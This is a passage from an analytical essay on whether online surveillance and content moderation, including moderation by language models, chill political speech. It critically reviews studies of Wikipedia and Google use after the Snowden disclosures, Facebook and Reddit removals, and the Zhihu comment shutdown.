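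One of their cases is Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom the Biden administration chose to lead a new board in the Department of Homeland Security. Critics attacked the board as a censor, which was fair political argument. But people also doctored videos of her, circulated her contact details and threatened her with rape and death while she was nine months pregnant. When the administration shut the board down, she resigned, closed her Twitter account and stayed silent for months.

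Surveys suggest that many less prominent people also hold back. In a 2016 American survey that Citron and Penney cite, 41% of women aged 15 to 29 said they censored themselves to avoid online harassment, compared with 33% of men of that age and 24% of internet users aged 30 and over. That survey covered posts of every kind. In a 2019 Finnish study, which is closer to politics, 28% of female municipal officials who had been targets of misogynistic hate speech said they had become less willing to make decisions that might set off more abuse. Both studies rely on self-reports, so anyone who discounts surveys about fear of moderation for that reason should discount these too.

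Suppose 1,000 people want to criticise the health minister. Under light moderation, threats from the minister's supporters silence 60 of them. A stricter filter cuts that number to 20, but fear of the filter silences another 25. The filter has created a new chill, yet 15 more people speak. If the filter misses many threats, and those threats still silence 50 people, the total silenced rises to 75, and fewer critics speak than under light moderation.

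This argument applies especially to dissent, because people who attack powerful figures often receive abuse from those figures' supporters. If the nurse receives forty threats after her post about the minister, a platform that leaves them up is hardly neutral. Penney similarly argues in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How Online Harms Regulation Empower Speech and Engagement* that legislation against online harms can encourage people to speak, especially women and minorities.

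The best answer is that the argument covers only some of what platforms moderate. Citron and Penney's main examples are stalking, threats, the publication of private details and intimate images shared without consent. Few defenders of dissent want to protect those. A platform can remove them and leave angry metaphors alone if its software can tell them apart. A poor filter may leave people exposed to abuse and also remove their own posts. EFF quotes the LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD as warning that moderation without nuance and human oversight can both fail to curb harassment and suppress legitimate LGBTQ content. Powerful people can also exploit the argument, since a minister who wants criticism removed has an incentive to call it abuse.

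### The platform's own right to choose

Another defence of moderation rests on platforms' rights and would hold even if the chill were large. Florida passed a law barring large platforms from removing or downgrading journalists' posts, and Texas barred them from moderating by viewpoint. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law, reasoning that it chilled censorship and not speech. Another kept Florida's on hold, reasoning that choosing what to publish is an editorial judgment. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court set aside both rulings for other reasons, but the majority agreed with the second court about editorial judgment. The majority thought it more dangerous for a government to correct the balance of private speech than to leave an imperfect private marketplace of ideas alone.

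Citron and Penney agree, and so does the Cato Institute, which compares a platform's rules to a newspaper's policy on opinion articles. Cato also raises a practical objection to laws that demand neutrality. The Islamic State and the Ku Klux Klan have viewpoints too, so a company that had to treat all viewpoints alike might prefer to ban contentious subjects altogether, and that neutral rule would remove the nurse's post too.

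Cato thinks platforms often remove too much, partly because the groups that want removals lobby hard while the loss of expression is spread thinly over everyone else. A company may also knowingly choose a crude rule because reviewers can apply it consistently. For example, "I might kill my ex" could be a threat, a joke or a song lyric, and banning the phrase is easier than deciding which one it is. Cato wants people who value free expression to argue with the companies, without help from the law.

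A platform's right to choose, however, only settles who may decide. It does not show that users are unafraid of the decisions, any more than an employer's right to dismiss people shows that employees speak their minds. It also leaves open how much a government may require a platform to disclose. The appeals court that blocked Florida's law accepted most of its disclosure rules, but it objected to requiring a thorough explanation for every removal, backed by heavy damages, because that would probably chill the platforms' own speech. European law does require reasons for individual decisions, so the strength of this defence depends a good deal on where the user lives.

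### Procedure as the remedy

People who trust procedure compare software with the reviewers it replaces. Those reviewers worked quickly, often for low pay, on material that could be horrific, and two of them might rule differently on the same post. Meta says its language models already make fewer errors than people. Even if software is no more accurate, it is easier to inspect. An auditor can give a model the same complaint with only the minister's name changed and repeat the test ten thousand times, which no human team would tolerate. A language model can also draft a reason for every decision at little cost, so a platform can no longer say that explanations are too expensive.

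Good procedure should then reduce fear in the way the deterrence account predicts. Take someone who gains 1 from posting, puts the chance of a penalty at 5%, and would lose 50 with her account. Her expected loss is 2.5, so she stays silent. Now suppose that an appeal costs her 1 in time and trouble, and that she believes it would restore the account 80% of the time. Her expected loss falls to

0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 50) = 0.55

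and she posts, although the platform makes as many mistakes as before. But if she thinks only one appeal in ten succeeds, her expected loss is still 2.3, and the appeal has made almost no difference. An appeal therefore has to work, and people have to know that it works.

The Santa Clara Principles are the best-known statement of what such a procedure should contain. Under the second version, from 2021, companies should use automated processes to remove posts or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes", and should publish how they build human rights and due process into moderation.

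In July 2026, EFF made eight recommendations that drew on these principles. Software should help human moderators, not replace them. Companies should disclose when and how they use it and audit it regularly for bias, above all in conflict zones, for marginalised communities and in languages with little training data. They should hold outside vendors to the same standards. They should also assess how their decisions affect human rights and publish the results. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and a human moderator should decide promptly. Lawmakers should neither force platforms to automate nor dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression.

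These recommendations partly conflict with the more optimistic case for software, because if a model errs less than a person, sending every appeal to a person could make some decisions worse. EFF allows that models might become more accurate with time, but considers this unproven. It wants a human decision in the meantime, whereas Meta has been moving review work toward automation. The Oversight Board may eventually take a position on such questions, since its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research toward industry-wide guidance.

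Those who hold these views want a moderation system whose mistakes people can see and correct, and they don't expect it to be perfect. McSherry (2026), in *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, calls perfect moderation at scale impossible but thinks powerful platforms still have to get reasonably close, especially when political participation depends on good information.

A strong reply from the opposing side is that an appeal helps only people who have posted. Someone who deletes a draft has no decision to contest. An appeals process can reassure her only if she has heard that it works, and platform appeals do not have a good reputation. Notices may even add to the fear. *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2020) studied automated copyright enforcement against 9,818 Twitter accounts and found evidence that people then posted less.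 American copyright law gives recipients of such notices a formal way to object, but this did not prevent the drop. However, copyright notices carry a legal threat that ordinary moderation notices lack, so ordinary notices may have a milder effect.

The legal scholar Hannah Bloch-Wehba raises a broader objection in *Automation in Moderation* (2020), arguing that laws encouraging platforms to screen posts automatically reduce transparency and accountability, create new information for surveillance, and strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. If she is right, fair procedures could lead people to accept a degree of monitoring they ought to resist, and would do little for anyone who stays quiet because every post is screened automatically.

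### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a company's freedom to choose against its users' freedom to speak. Much of the rest depends on five factual questions.

1. Does being watched change what people read and say? Penney's conformity theory requires that it does, even without a penalty. Sceptics expect people to report unease and then carry on. If watching alone silences people, better appeals will not bring them back.

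2. Does expecting moderation change what people write? A platform can moderate a post without exposing its author to the police, so findings about government surveillance may not carry over. Sceptics expect changes of tone at most, while those who study abuse expect some people to say more.

3. Do platforms wrongly remove political criticism more often than other posts? If they do, critics have good reason to be careful.

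4. Do appeals repair the harm? A high overturn rate could mean that appeals work well or that the original decisions were bad. It also matters how quickly a post returns, and whether its author then writes as freely as before.

5. Do language models treat criticism of different powerful actors alike? Human reviewers have biases that partly cancel out when thousands of people make the decisions. A single model that is gentler on one government, or on the company that built it, would repeat that bias in every post it judges.

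## Whether being watched changes what people read and say

On 6 June 2013 the Guardian journalist Glenn Greenwald began to publish secret documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and six other companies. Some of these firms had taken part for years, so the surveillance hardly changed that week, but millions of people learned of it. Much of the evidence on chilling effects online comes from comparing what people read before and after that week.

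### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) used Wikipedia's public data on how often people open each article. Penney chose 48 articles, from "dirty bomb" to "Iran" and "Hamas", to match words that the US Department of Homeland Security had listed under "terrorism" for staff who monitor social media. He did not assume that readers knew of the list. People opened these articles about 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the topics. They expected little trouble with the government from reading about them (an average of 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5), but rated their tendency to avoid a topic if they knew the government was watching somewhat higher (2.62).

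Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or about 19%. Two averages can mislead, because if readership had already been sinking for a year, the second would be lower even if nothing had happened in June. Penney therefore used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, and estimates whether the line jumps or changes slope at the break:

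views = β0 + β1 × month + β2 × after + β3 × months since the break + error

β0 is the starting level and β1 is the monthly trend before the disclosures. "After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, so β2 is the immediate change in level and β3 is the change in the trend.

In Penney's first estimate, monthly views dropped by 995,085 at the break, a third of the total for May. The "Hamas" article distorted that figure. It drew about 72,000 views in most months, but 928,533 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or about 24%, and monthly views, which had been rising by 41,000 a month, began to fall by 26,000 a month.

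An interrupted time series can show that something changed around a certain time by more than ordinary monthly variation would explain, but it cannot by itself show why. To identify the cause, researchers must also argue that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else important happened around the same time. Comparison groups help because a general decline in Wikipedia use should affect them too. Penney used several, including articles on domestic security agencies and on infrastructure such as bridges. These topics come from the same government list, but people are unlikely to worry about reading them.

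| Group of articles | Estimated fall in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | 24% |
| 30 of the most sensitive on terrorism | 26% (25% corrected) |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% (7% corrected) |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Neighbouring months tend to resemble each other, so 32 months of data contain less information than 32 unrelated measurements would. The corrected figures account for this.

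The site-wide fall of 15% accounts for more than half of the drop in the terrorism articles. The remaining drop of roughly 10 percentage points, which the disclosures could explain, would still be a lot of reading. But the comparison with the security articles is weaker evidence than it appears. Penney describes their 19% fall as statistically insignificant, although his appendix gives a p-value of 0.010, well below the usual limit of 0.05. The fall loses significance only after the correction. Even then, a significant fall in one group and an insignificant fall in another don't show that the two groups differ. The corrected gap of 18 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, based on the published standard errors and assuming the groups are independent, so it could be chance. The gap with the infrastructure articles is better evidence because it is more than twice its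 standard error.

If fear drove the decline, the articles that raters found most sensitive should have lost many more readers than the rest. Subtracting the 30 sensitive articles from the full set of 47 gives a rough estimate for the other 17. Sixteen of these are milder, such as "Iran", "Pakistan" and "Irish Republican Army". The other is "ammonium nitrate", a sensitive topic that Penney dropped from the smaller group because one extreme month skewed the results. Readership of these 17 fell by a little over 22%, nearly as much as for the 30. After allowing for the site-wide fall, the 17 lost about 7 percentage points and the 30 lost about 11. The difference is in the direction expected from a chilling effect, but it is small, and the presence of "ammonium nitrate" among the 17 makes it less certain.

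### What else happened that spring

The rival explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that events in the news caused the apparent drop. On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and two days later a fertiliser plant blew up in West, Texas. Many people presumably looked up improvised explosives and terrorism in the weeks that followed. High readership in April and May would have made the trend before the break steeper, and the return to normal would have looked like a sudden drop in June. The extreme month for "ammonium nitrate" was probably April, because of the Texas explosion, but dropping that article does not remove the effect of the Boston bombing on the others.

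The season may matter too. Students read less Wikipedia once the school year ends, and Penney's equation has no term for the time of year. The data include only three Junes, too few to estimate a seasonal effect well.

Penney took the articles from a government department's list rather than picking ones whose traffic had fallen, so the choice of articles is less of a problem than it might seem. The list is a sensible place to look for topics that interest the authorities, but a poor guide to what ordinary readers fear. It is also short enough for a few popular articles to dominate the total page views. The data count views, not people, and do not show where the readers were. Somebody who stopped opening the Wikipedia article "dirty bomb" may have read about the subject elsewhere.

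### Google searches

The study of Google searches deals better with some of these problems. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker followed 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Some came from a Homeland Security list, others were merely embarrassing, and the rest were among Google's most popular searches that year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get somebody into trouble with the US government, a friend, an employer or their family. The analysis then compared terms within the same week:

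search volume = β × sensitivity × after + effects of the term, the country and the week

The week effect removes anything that raises or lowers all searches together, such as a holiday. β then measures how much more the sensitive terms fell than the others.

Searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points on an index that averaged 13, a decline that Marthews and Tucker put at roughly 10%. In the United States alone, they fell by more than three points. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell significantly in the other countries but not in the United States. This difference is consistent with Americans fearing their government in particular, while people elsewhere may have worried more generally about who could see their searches.

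Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis for 2012 with a false disclosure date in early June and found no effect, which makes an ordinary summer dip less likely. They also narrowed the data to five weeks on either side of the disclosures, which excludes the Boston Marathon bombing, and the estimate for the United States barely changed. Searches about terrorism could still have been returning to normal in May, but the bombing cannot explain nearly as much of the drop in searches as it might of the drop in Wikipedia views.

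Marthews and Tucker's check for an effect of news coverage is much weaker. They controlled for the number of stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, and the estimates stayed the same to the third decimal place, which they took as reassuring. But that number is the same for every search term in a given country and week, so it could never have explained why searches for sensitive terms fell more than others. The count also leaves out stories about terrorism.

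The estimated size of the effect changed between versions. Tucker's own summary, published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, gave a fall of about 5% in American searches for sensitive terms, half the later headline figure. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) accepted that there had been a small change but called it a "wild exaggeration" to report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The ratings partly support that caution. Even the terms from the government list scored only 1.62 out of 5 for likely trouble, because the list includes words such as "agriculture" and "symptoms". A term could therefore score above average without being alarming.

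Few people took their searches to a more private service instead. At the end of 2013 DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, still had only 0.4% of Google's traffic.

Marthews and Tucker later reviewed this research in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) and wrote that the debate could move on from whether surveillance has a chilling effect to what to do about it. That was probably premature. Some effect on reading is more likely than not, because two studies with different data and weaknesses found effects in the same direction. But both studies depend on the same event, and neither measured what people said. For the topics concerned, the effect on reading could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to perhaps 10%.

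### Opinions that people think are unpopular

*Under Surveillance* (2016), an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, dealt more directly with political speech. It built on the "spiral of silence", a theory that the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published in 1974. Noelle-Neumann thought that people constantly gauge which opinions are gaining support, and that those who believe they are in the minority go quiet because they fear isolation. Their silence makes the majority look larger than it is, which discourages others from speaking.

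Stoycheff showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. A randomly chosen group had first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. Everyone then said what they thought of the strikes, what they thought other Americans believed, and whether they would comment on or share the post.

Most of those who had read the reminder were less willing to express a view they believed was unpopular. The pattern was strongest among people who considered the surveillance justified. Those who disapproved of it were about equally reluctant whether or not they expected others to agree. Fear of punishment alone doesn't easily explain this result, since someone with "nothing to hide" should have nothing to fear. Penney's account of chilling effects as conformity fits the result better.

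Unlike the Wikipedia and Google studies, this experiment assigned people to groups at random, so neither Boston nor the school holidays could have affected one group and not the other. But participants only reported what they would do about an imaginary post, right after a reminder more prominent than anything Facebook shows its users. The result also depends on how the reminder, the perceived majority and the participant's attitude to surveillance combine, and 255 people are too few to estimate this precisely.

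In *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), Jörg Matthes and two colleagues pooled 66 studies of the spiral of silence theory, with more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of about 0.10 between the support people perceive for their opinion and their willingness to express it, so perceived support accounts for about 1% of the variation in that willingness. The link was considerably stronger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours. Stoycheff's experiment suggests that surveillance may amplify the effect, but the effect is small on average.

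A related idea is that feeling watched changes how people behave even when no one can punish them. Psychologists have tested this by putting pictures of eyes on walls and screens. Early experiments reported that the pictures made people more generous, but when Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the research in 2017, they found no reliable effect. Pictures of eyes are a poor substitute for NSA surveillance, but the finding is still a reason to be cautious about claims that being watched has a large effect when it carries no possible consequence.

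### What people report about themselves

Surveys give conflicting answers, depending largely on whom they ask. In a survey by PEN, the American writers' organisation, 28% of the members who responded in late 2013 said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. O'Neal (2015) reviewed research on surveillance after the attacks of September 2001 and found "one consistent conclusion: knowledge of surveillance changes behavior." But Keller, in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, mentions a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, a group with more reason than most to expect government attention. In that survey, 70.7% of respondents believed that the authorities were monitoring them, yet 89.1% reported no change in what they did online.

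In Germany, mistrust of how governments and companies handle data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority of internet users reported managing their personal data differently. It seems people can be well aware of surveillance and dislike it without doing much about it. The writers in the PEN survey may have been unusual because they often contact sources abroad and write about sensitive subjects, or those who felt affected may have been more likely to answer.

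A British survey published in 2025 covered posting instead of reading. The 548 participants, recruited mainly through social media, answered a 12-item Chilling Effect Scale with statements such as "I worry about being punished by the government for my political views". Very liberal participants were the most willing to speak out, averaging 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.00 for conservatives and 2.16 for people who called themselves non-political. Men averaged half a point higher than women.

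People who worried more about punishment were less willing to speak, but the association was modest: −0.14 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.75 for a general readiness to take risks. Worry was more strongly associated with the tendency to stay silent, at 0.23, compared with −0.31 for readiness to take risks. Average worry was about 2.6, below the middle of the worry scale.

The researchers attribute much of the reluctance to vague regulation, in particular the phrase "legal but harmful" in the debate about the UK's Online Safety Act. The survey cannot support that claim, because it was conducted only once, with no comparison from before the Act, and did not test whether participants knew what the Act says. The government had dropped its proposed duties on "legal but harmful" material for adults before Parliament passed the law. Participants might have feared the phrase anyway, but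 finding out would require asking them. The low score of the non-political group, which had only 32 people, is also hard to interpret as fear, because people with little interest in politics have little to say about it.

### Where governments punish critics

Surveillance is most likely to chill speech where the authorities arrest people for what they write. Interviews from such countries describe effects beyond people posting less. *"I started seeing shadows everywhere"* (2023), by Amy Stevens and colleagues, reports interviews with people in Zimbabwe whom the state or its allies had put under surveillance. The surveillance combined social media monitoring with informants and people who followed them in person. Interviewees described losing trust in colleagues and friends, and human rights defenders found it harder to organise. The surveillance also affected people around them who had not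 been targets.

Interviews like these have no comparison group and cannot provide a rate for the whole population, but they can reveal effects that counting posts would miss. For example, an activist may keep posting but no longer trust anyone enough to plan a meeting.

The evidence from Hong Kong is mixed. The panel study found no direct effect of the national security law on political expression, but Daymude and colleagues cite a study that observed Twitter accounts and found that users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after the law. Both results may be right, since the people most likely to delete an account are probably also the least likely to answer a survey. The deletions show that fear of retrospective punishment can remove speech that people have already published. The Wikipedia study could not have found an equivalent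 effect, because readers cannot undo having read an article.

### Software that reads visa holders' posts

Older forms of surveillance needed many people. Marthews and Tucker point out that even East Germany kept files on only a little more than a third of its population. Software makes it believable that a government reads everyone's posts, which could make people think they are more likely to get into trouble, even if officials act on very few posts.

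Recent US monitoring of foreign students' social media is a rough test of whether being watched changes what people say. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. That month immigration officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a Palestinian activist at Columbia University, and Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student who had co-written an opinion article critical of Israel. In June the department told student visa applicants to make their social media profiles public.

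The American Association of University Professors sued the government, and several foreign academics testified about what they had stopped doing. Nadje Al-Ali, a German professor at Brown University and a US permanent resident, had cancelled research travel to Iraq and Lebanon, stayed away from protests against President Trump, and dropped plans for a feminist critique of Hamas. In September 2025, federal judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for their pro-Palestinian speech, and found that it had meant to frighten others into silence.

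Al-Ali did not write her article criticizing Hamas. The government said it was looking for Hamas supporters, so a critique should have been safe, but a hurried reviewer or a keyword-matching program might have flagged it for its subject alone. She therefore avoided the topic altogether, as Schauer's theory of mistaken punishment would predict.

Three labour unions, with lawyers from EFF, brought a second case in October 2025 over the monitoring of visa holders' accounts. The unions had surveyed their members. Among respondents who knew about the monitoring, more than 60% in the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students, and more than 30% in the Communications Workers of America said they had changed what they did on social media. Noncitizens reported higher rates in both unions. These figures are large compared with any from 2013, but the unions collected them for a lawsuit,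 people who had changed their habits had more reason to respond, and the percentages exclude members who had never heard of the programme.

Unlike the Wikipedia and Google studies, this evidence concerns actual speech on political subjects, but it shows much less about the effect of AI. The academics were reacting to arrests they had seen on the news, and the trial revealed that government analysts did a good deal of manual work, compiling reports on protesters from a list of about 5,000 names, mostly taken from an activist website. To isolate the effect of AI, one would need a comparison that the court cases do not offer, between people who expect a program to read their posts and people who expect an official to read them, with both groups facing the same risk of deportation.

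### From governments to platforms

Facebook can take away a post, an audience or an account, but it can't imprison or deport people as a government can. The fear that keeps a German professor from writing about Hamas may therefore tell us little about a British nurse who wants to complain about a minister and would at worst lose her photographs and contacts. Findings from Zimbabwe and Hong Kong apply least to Facebook, because the people there feared violence and prison.

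The perceived chance of a penalty matters as much as its severity, though. If someone counts deportation as a loss of 50,000 units and puts the chance at one in 500,000, the expected loss is 0.1, the same as for a 5% chance of losing a post they value at 2. Platform penalties are far more common than arrests over posts, and users see them happen to themselves and their friends. Someone who has never met a person troubled by the NSA may know several people who have had a Facebook post removed.

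Visible moderation may even be a stronger reminder of being watched than mass surveillance. Marthews and Tucker observe that a driver who notices a police car gets a much clearer sign of official interest than one who has only heard of mass surveillance. A removal notice is like the police car because the author learns from it that the platform has judged that particular post. A secret demotion is closer to the NSA's monitoring. Daymude and colleagues note that in Penney's 2017 survey, too, personal legal threats and knowing for certain about government surveillance led to more self-censorship than a statute did. However, a strike against an account is far less threatening than a lawsuit.

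The effect on posting is harder to judge, because the fall in Wikipedia views sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how many posts people might withhold. A person who looks up "dirty bomb" can easily do without the information, so a slight worry may be enough to stop the search. Someone who posts about a hospital closure may badly want other people to know, and has already accepted that they will see her name. This suggests that worry about being watched would deter posting less than reading. On the other hand, a post is public and lasting, and it exposes its author to colleagues and strangers as well as to the authorities, which could deter people more.

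The effects of being watched by a government and by a platform can't always be separated. PRISM drew on data held by platforms, and officials who screen visa holders read their social media posts. A foreign student who deletes an Instagram post about Gaza may be worried about those officials rather than Instagram's rules. In that case, counting the deletion as an effect of moderation would blame the wrong institution, and a fairer appeals process at Meta would not lead the student to repost it.

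## Whether people speak differently when they expect moderation

If Facebook deletes a nurse's comment about the health minister, what she writes the next week is a reaction to a penalty she has received. If a colleague's comment is deleted instead, she may react to that. If neither has happened, she may still hold back because she assumes that software will screen what she writes. This last case is a pure chilling effect, and it is the hardest to study because someone who drops an idea before posting leaves no record. Researchers know most about people whose own posts were removed, since a platform has a record of exactly when it acted and what the person did afterwards.

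### What people do after Facebook deletes a comment

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West analysed 412 million public comments that American adults wrote in English between June and August 2022. They studied the classifier for violence and incitement, which might catch a comment such as "Drag the health minister out of office". Cheng worked at Meta, and the other two at EPFL, a Swiss university.

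Facebook acted on this classifier's score at two thresholds. It hid comments that scored above the lower one, so readers saw them only if they switched from the default view to "all comments". It immediately deleted comments that scored above the higher one and warned their authors. Authors with a recent violation also lost the right to post for 24 hours.

The thresholds let researchers compare similar people when only some have had a comment deleted. Comparing everyone whose comments Facebook deleted with everybody else would tell us little, because people who write violent comments differ from others in many ways. Suppose Facebook deletes comments that score 0.95 or higher. Comments that score 0.949 and 0.951 are practically the same, and so, on average, are their authors, but Facebook deletes only the second. If the authors' later behaviour changes abruptly at 0.95, deletion is very probably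 the cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a randomised experiment without requiring the platform to leave dangerous posts up on purpose.

The cut is not perfectly clean, since a user's report can bring down a comment below the threshold and other systems can spare one above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides one jump by another:

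effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

For example, if the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and commenters just above it later write two fewer comments than those just below it, then a deletion reduces later commenting by 2 ÷ 0.5, or four comments.

The table shows results for people with no recent violation. An "intervention" is a later comment that Facebook hid or deleted. Each row covers everything since the deletion, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

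| Days since deletion | Change in comments and posts | Change in interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) |
| 14 | −5.72 (−9.25 to −2.19) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) |
| 21 | −3.95 (−9.38 to 1.48) | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| 28 | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) |

People just below the threshold for deletion wrote about 13 comments in the first week and drew 0.23 interventions, on average. Deletion reduced commenting by roughly a third that week and halved interventions. Over four weeks, the fall in interventions persisted, but the fall in commenting was no longer distinguishable from zero. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

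That counts against the idea that a single deletion drives people away for good, though less firmly than the summary suggests, because the four-week interval for commenting includes a loss of ten comments. If people went back to normal after the first week but never made up for the comments they hadn't posted, the four-week figure would be about −4.5, well inside that interval.

In the first week, people wrote 4.55 fewer comments but drew only 0.12 fewer interventions, so nearly all the missing comments would have passed the filter. The drop could reflect a brief chill, or it could reflect arguments that ended early because a deleted comment gets no replies for its author to answer. Evidence from short threads supports the second explanation. When Facebook deleted a comment in a thread with 20 or fewer comments, other people went on to write about seven fewer comments there. Facebook showed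 them no sign of the deletion, so it can't have frightened them.

More fundamentally, the design cannot detect a chilling effect that all users share, because it compares users just above the threshold with users just below it. Both groups use Facebook, have heard the same stories about it and presumably share the same fears, so the comparison cancels out any effect those fears have on everyone. Even if a platform had silenced half its users in advance, this method would not show it.

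The study did not isolate political criticism either, and it counted comments without examining their topics. Someone who wrote as much as before but switched from criticizing the minister to discussing football would appear unaffected. Fewer interventions can mean that people stopped making threats, or that they learned to phrase them in ways the classifier missed. Comments that score near a deletion threshold often break the rule, so much of the deterrence was probably the kind Schauer called benign.

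Hiding a comment had no significant effect on anything the study measured. The first-week estimate, from more than 720,000 people, was about half a comment fewer, and the data rule out a drop much larger than 1.4 comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that hiding might matter more at a different threshold. A simpler explanation is that Facebook warned users only when it deleted something, so people whose comments were hidden probably didn't notice. Comments just below the deletion threshold were mostly hidden rather than left alone, so the estimates for deletion are too low if hiding does have some effect.

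### Bots and human moderators on Reddit

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, often with simple bots, and frequently post a public explanation when they remove something. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) used those explanations to follow 9.3 million users through 11.8 million removals between 2021 and 2025. They compared each person's posting before and after a removal, and treated a drop steeper than 95% of users normally show as probable self-censorship.

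People were less likely to withdraw after a bot removed their post than after a moderator did. The average probability of withdrawal was 7.2 percentage points lower than for removals from a moderator's personal account, and 8.5 points lower than for removals from "modteam" accounts, which moderators share and which hide who acted. Zhou and colleagues think that a bot seems to apply a rule without judging the person, whereas an anonymous team account makes an appeal feel hopeless.

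If Zhou and colleagues are right, replacing human reviewers with software might reduce the chilling effect. But their data are observational, and bots and people handle different cases. The difference between bot and human removals remained when they compared removals for the same type of violation, but human moderators may still handle the worse offences within each type. They also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, and Reddit's bots mostly follow rules written by a community's own moderators, so they are a poor proxy for a large language model at Meta. The study's measure of self-censorship would also include someone who lost interest in the forum.

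Longer explanations were associated with more repeat violations, especially after removals for harmful content. This gives some reason to doubt that fuller explanations reassure people.

### Watching moderation happen to others

People may post more after seeing an explanation of why someone else's content was removed. In 2024, Shagun Jhaver and two colleagues reported that users of two large Reddit communities who saw such explanations later posted more than similar users who had not. The researchers matched users statistically instead of assigning them at random, so those who saw the explanations may have been growing more active anyway.

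Moderation on Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site, came without an explanation. On 20 December 2021, Beijing's internet regulator told Zhihu to clean up its content. Zhihu switched off comments across the site that day and hid the existing ones. It restored commenting a week later, after further moderation that it never described. The shutdown did not apply to answers, the site's main content.

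Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *A Blessing or a Curse?*, tested whether people wrote fewer answers anyway. They followed 7,969 questions posted in the week before the shutdown and compared them with 7,970 questions on similar subjects from September. Questions attract fewer answers as they age, so the researchers used the September group to measure the normal decline. They then subtracted it, a method called difference-in-differences, to find the change that the shutdown might explain.

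Answers fell by an extra 2.1% during the shutdown and 4% in the three weeks after it. In those three weeks, the fall was 6% on questions about news, emotions and society, but small and not significant on engineering, law and other professional subjects. The answers people did write were longer, more concrete and more similar to earlier answers. This would fit Penney's conformity theory, in which people facing an unclear rule copy one another.

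The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. A typical question received no answers on about seven days in eight, and a percentage change means little for a count that is mostly zero. When Zhang and colleagues drew their comparison questions from November instead, the estimated effect was about 25 times larger for the shutdown and more than six times larger for the weeks after. They describe these results as consistent with the main ones, but only the direction is consistent.

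Zhang and colleagues also report that ordinary answers declined while harmful ones did not, which they see as a sign of chilling. But only 7% of the answers were harmful, and the analysis split those into six categories. If harmful answers had declined by the same proportion as ordinary ones, the drop in each category would have been too small to detect.

Fear can't explain the whole decline, because the pages also drew fewer visitors. Zhang and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the loss during the shutdown, and 8% of the loss afterwards, to this lower traffic. Users who were afraid may have feared the regulator more than Zhihu.

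### A model in which the audience does the silencing

Moderation can also change how people expect others to receive their posts. Bao and Liu (2025) argue this in *Spiral of Silence*, using a mathematical model and no new data. In the model, users belong to a majority or a minority, and some in each group write toxic posts. The platform removes some toxic posts but no civil ones, so civil authors have no reason to fear removal. With fewer posts competing for attention, each remaining post reaches more readers, which helps authors whom most readers like and hurts those whom most readers dislike.

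Readers in the model dislike toxic posts and posts from the other side. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to the author's side. If a dislike hurts an author as much as a like pleases her, the average reaction to a civil post works out to

1/4 − α × (share of readers on the other side)

Suppose 70% of readers support the health minister and α, which measures how much readers care about sides, is 0.5. A supporter's civil post earns 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.3, or +0.10 per reader, while a critic's earns 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.7, or −0.10. Stricter moderation brings both more readers, so the supporter writes more and the critic writes less, although the rules treat them alike. With these group sizes, this happens whenever α is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Both write more if α is below that range and less if it is above.

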